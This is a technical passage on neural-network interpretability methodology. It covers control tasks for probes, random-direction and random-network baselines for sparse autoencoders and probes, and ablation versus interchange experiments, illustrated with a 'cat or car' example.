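Later work questioned what a control task measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper disputes the assumption that activations cannot contain random labels, which would mean that any success in learning them is due to the probe alone.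 Each random label depends only on the word, which the activations do encode.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that the probe has to memorize word by word take more bits to send than labels that follow a simple rule. According to the paper, this measure, unlike selectivity, does not require careful tuning of the probe's size.

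Researchers still use control tasks. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on small models that track whether a count is odd or even reached at least 99.97% accuracy on the real labels, but stayed within 0.2 points of 50% when the researchers shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. Other researchers choose their random labels to rule out a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting a hidden state would succeed. Transplants of states from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting the position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat this control.

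A probe for "cat or car" would easily beat one trained on random labels, since the layer encodes both cats and cars. The probe would therefore have high selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That inference is too strong here, because the layer could encode cats and cars separately. A better control would use other arbitrary pairs, such as "violin or snow" and "owl or teapot". If probes predict those pairs just as accurately, the result for "cat or car" is no reason to think that the network groups cats with cars.

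### Random directions

The same doubt applies to lists of activating inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images that most activate a single unit with those that lie furthest along a random direction. In a network that classified handwritten digits, one unit's top images shared a diagonal stroke, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. A larger network gave similar results with photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units were no better than random directions for this kind of inspection. They judged the images by eye, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

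The study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues included a blind version of this comparison. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists for 33 random directions and 80% of the lists for neurons. The patterns were about equally strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. With so few lists, the team could have missed a modest difference, but the results show that a coherent list is not evidence that a direction is special.

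The pentagon of properties helps explain this, since any arrow in its plane lies within 36 degrees of one of the five directions. An arrow 10 degrees from the cat direction, on the side of the car direction, gives 0.98 for cats and 0.47 for cars, so its top images will all be cats. Neuron A is exactly halfway between the two, so its list is mixed. Arrows drawn at random will produce both kinds of list, even though training gave none of them a role.

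This objection concerns the evidence from lists, not neurons. Shi and colleagues note that such a comparison can rule out a description without establishing whether the model uses the direction.

Random directions also do surprisingly well as the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random dictionary directions. The second could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had random encoder weights, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent.

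The second kind came closest to ordinary autoencoders. When a language model used latents' descriptions to judge whether passages would activate them, its accuracy averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary latents. But the cosine limit of 0.8 is loose enough that these latents could still learn a great deal. It allows a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, whereas two random directions in the studied model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

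Completely fixed random directions are a better test, and the results depend on the measure. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single latent that best detected a concept such as sentiment or the language of a text. Its accuracy was 0.70 with random directions, the same as for ordinary latents. Among 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by chance. Fixed directions explained only 58% of the variation in activations, against 85% for ordinary latents. They also scored lower, about 0.6 against 0.73, on edits such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without changing the language its people speak. The autoencoder with fixed directions still learned which inputs should activate each latent, so its latents were not completely random.

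The team also ran the opposite check, on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the directions they were built from.

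### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the network instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

1. the ordinary trained model;
2. the model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance;
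3. the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the vectors that stand for tokens at the start and end of the model);
4. the model as it was before its first training step;
5. a control, in which the trained model received fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 random latents. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The control scored near chance, as expected. In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three randomized versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the randomized ones, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found earlier, that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

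The latents themselves looked less alike. In the randomized models, most responded to one token or a few, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". One responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some latents had both high entropy and accurate descriptions. In the randomized models, the latents that responded to more kinds of token had worse descriptions.

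A unit can get a disjunctive description even in a network that has learned nothing. One latent from an untrained model was described as responding to people who train others, units of measurement, and abbreviations for technologies. In its three strongest examples, the latent activated on the word "trainers", and two of those examples were passages about shoes or tennis coaching. The other parts of the description may reflect weaker activations, or the describing model may have made them up.

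Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text already has the sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to recover, and random layers preserve it. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of properties, most of them absent, and D holds their directions, multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z unchanged, and an autoencoder can still recover the properties. The second explanation is that random layers create or strengthen this structure. When the researchers passed word vectors through a small random network, an autoencoder could describe the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. They found some support for both and left open which matters more.

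On the first explanation, the autoencoder finds structure in the text rather than in the network. A latent for "papers" in a random network tracks a real property of the input, but the network does nothing useful with that property. Anyone who thinks a representation must have a use or a history of selection will say that this latent represents nothing, even though its list of activating inputs and its description are as good as many from a trained model.

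### Comparing a result with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately left out a standard correction for multiple comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons and the usual threshold of 0.05, about 50 will look significant by chance.

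*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and that this correction would solve only the easy part of it. The harder cases involve effects that are large compared with guessing but not compared with a random network. The paper therefore proposes running the same method on B random versions of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

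If none of 100 random versions matches the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty versions are enough to get p below 0.05.

The researchers applied this test to probes that predicted whether a film review was positive from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none had results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 random versions of the model. This is probably because words such as "terrible" are strong evidence of whether a review is positive, and random layers preserve information about which words occurred. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random versions.

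A third experiment shows why the choice of random network matters. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, so the researchers kept the embeddings and randomized only the layers above. Probes on the last layer of these randomized networks explained 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better, which suggests that those layers added some geographical structure beyond what was in the embeddings.

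A "cat or car" probe would probably pass this test too. Training makes a classifier better at telling cats and cars from other things, so the probe should do better on the trained network than on random ones. A probe for "violin or snow" should also do better on the trained network.

The paper's more fundamental objection is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same results, and that more data or better statistics won't show which is right. In its smallest example, a network copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs "A or B". Deleting either node changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. These results fit "the network works through A" and "the network works through B" equally well. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. Instead of deleting A, one can set it to 1 when X is 0. The output then changes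 to 1, which would not happen if the network worked only through B. Setting B to 1 has the same effect, so the network must use both.

### Whether the network uses the direction

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate the claims that different experiments support. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but the result does not show that those activations are *the* mechanism of refusal.

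We can work out what such interventions would show for a "cat or car" probe in two networks. Suppose a layer has a cat score and a car score along perpendicular directions, and the probe's direction is halfway between them. A cat photograph is at the point (1, 0), and an empty street is at (0, 0). One network has separate later neurons for cats and for cars, max(0, cat − 0.5) and max(0, car − 0.5). The other is the driveway alarm, which has a single later neuron, max(0, cat + car − 0.5).

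Ablating the probe's direction subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it. For the cat photograph, this part is (0.5, 0.5), so ablation leaves (0.5, −0.5). An interchange instead copies this part from one input's activation to another's. Copying it from the cat photograph to the empty street gives (0.5, 0.5).

| Input to the later neurons | Cat neuron | Car neuron | Alarm neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
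| Cat photograph (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cat photograph after ablation (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty street (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty street after interchange (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ablation switches off both the cat neuron and the alarm neuron, so it cannot show which network the researcher has. Ablating the direction halfway between cats and violins would switch off the cat neuron just as well. The interchange does distinguish the networks, because the alarm neuron activates as it would for a real cat, while the separate cat and car neurons each receive half the input they would get from a real cat or car and stay off. This result depends on the thresholds of the separate neurons. If they activated above 0.3, both would respond weakly, and the researcher would have to check whether the network's output then indicated a cat and a car or something else.

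Ablation can also fail in the other direction, by seeming to remove information that a later layer can still use. *Refit the Probe* warns of this in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". After ablation, cats are at (0.5, −0.5), cars at (−0.5, 0.5) and empty streets still at (0, 0). No linear probe on these two scores can now separate cats and cars from streets, but two ReLU neurons in a later layer can, by adding the positive part of each score.

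Interchanges also need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that interchanges can appear to confirm a proposed explanation even in a random network if the mapping between activations and the explanation is flexible enough. A fixed direction from a linear probe is less flexible, but the researcher should still repeat the experiment with other pairs of objects.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, introduced a measure that compares two directions with mixtures of them. Small changes to a language model's early activations have little effect on its later layers, and the effect grows sharply beyond a certain size. They measured how far they had to push along each of two directions, and along mixtures of the two, before the change in a late layer crossed a threshold. If t₁ and t₂ are the pushes needed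 along each direction alone, and s₁ and s₂ are the two parts of a mixed push that just reaches the threshold, they fitted the exponent p in

(s₁/t₁)^p + (s₂/t₂)^p = 1

When p is 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs the same total push as either direction alone, so neither is special. When p is above 2, the mixture needs a bigger push.

The median p was 2.30 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.19 for autoencoder latents. It was 2.02 for random directions and for average differences between unrelated prompts, which share the general shape of the model's activations but no concept. The result for contrasting prompts held in six language models, and rotating those directions toward random ones steadily lowered p to 2. The effect is small, since at 2.3 an even mixture needs only about 5% more push. In a toy network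 with known true directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and imperfect alignment lowered it, so the directions in the language models may be rough approximations of better ones.

This measure applies to "cat or car" because the probe's direction is a mixture of the cat and car directions. A value above 2 would suggest that the network treats cats and cars as separate properties and that the probe's direction is something the researcher made. If later layers responded only to the sum of the two scores, as in the driveway alarm, the pushes would add up, the exponent would be 1, and an even mixture would need about 29% less push than either direction alone. That is a prediction from the formula, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested language models and did not look for disjunctions.

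A high exponent alone would not show that the cat direction represents cats. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also note that the model might pull unusual activations back toward familiar ones without treating any fixed set of directions as special.
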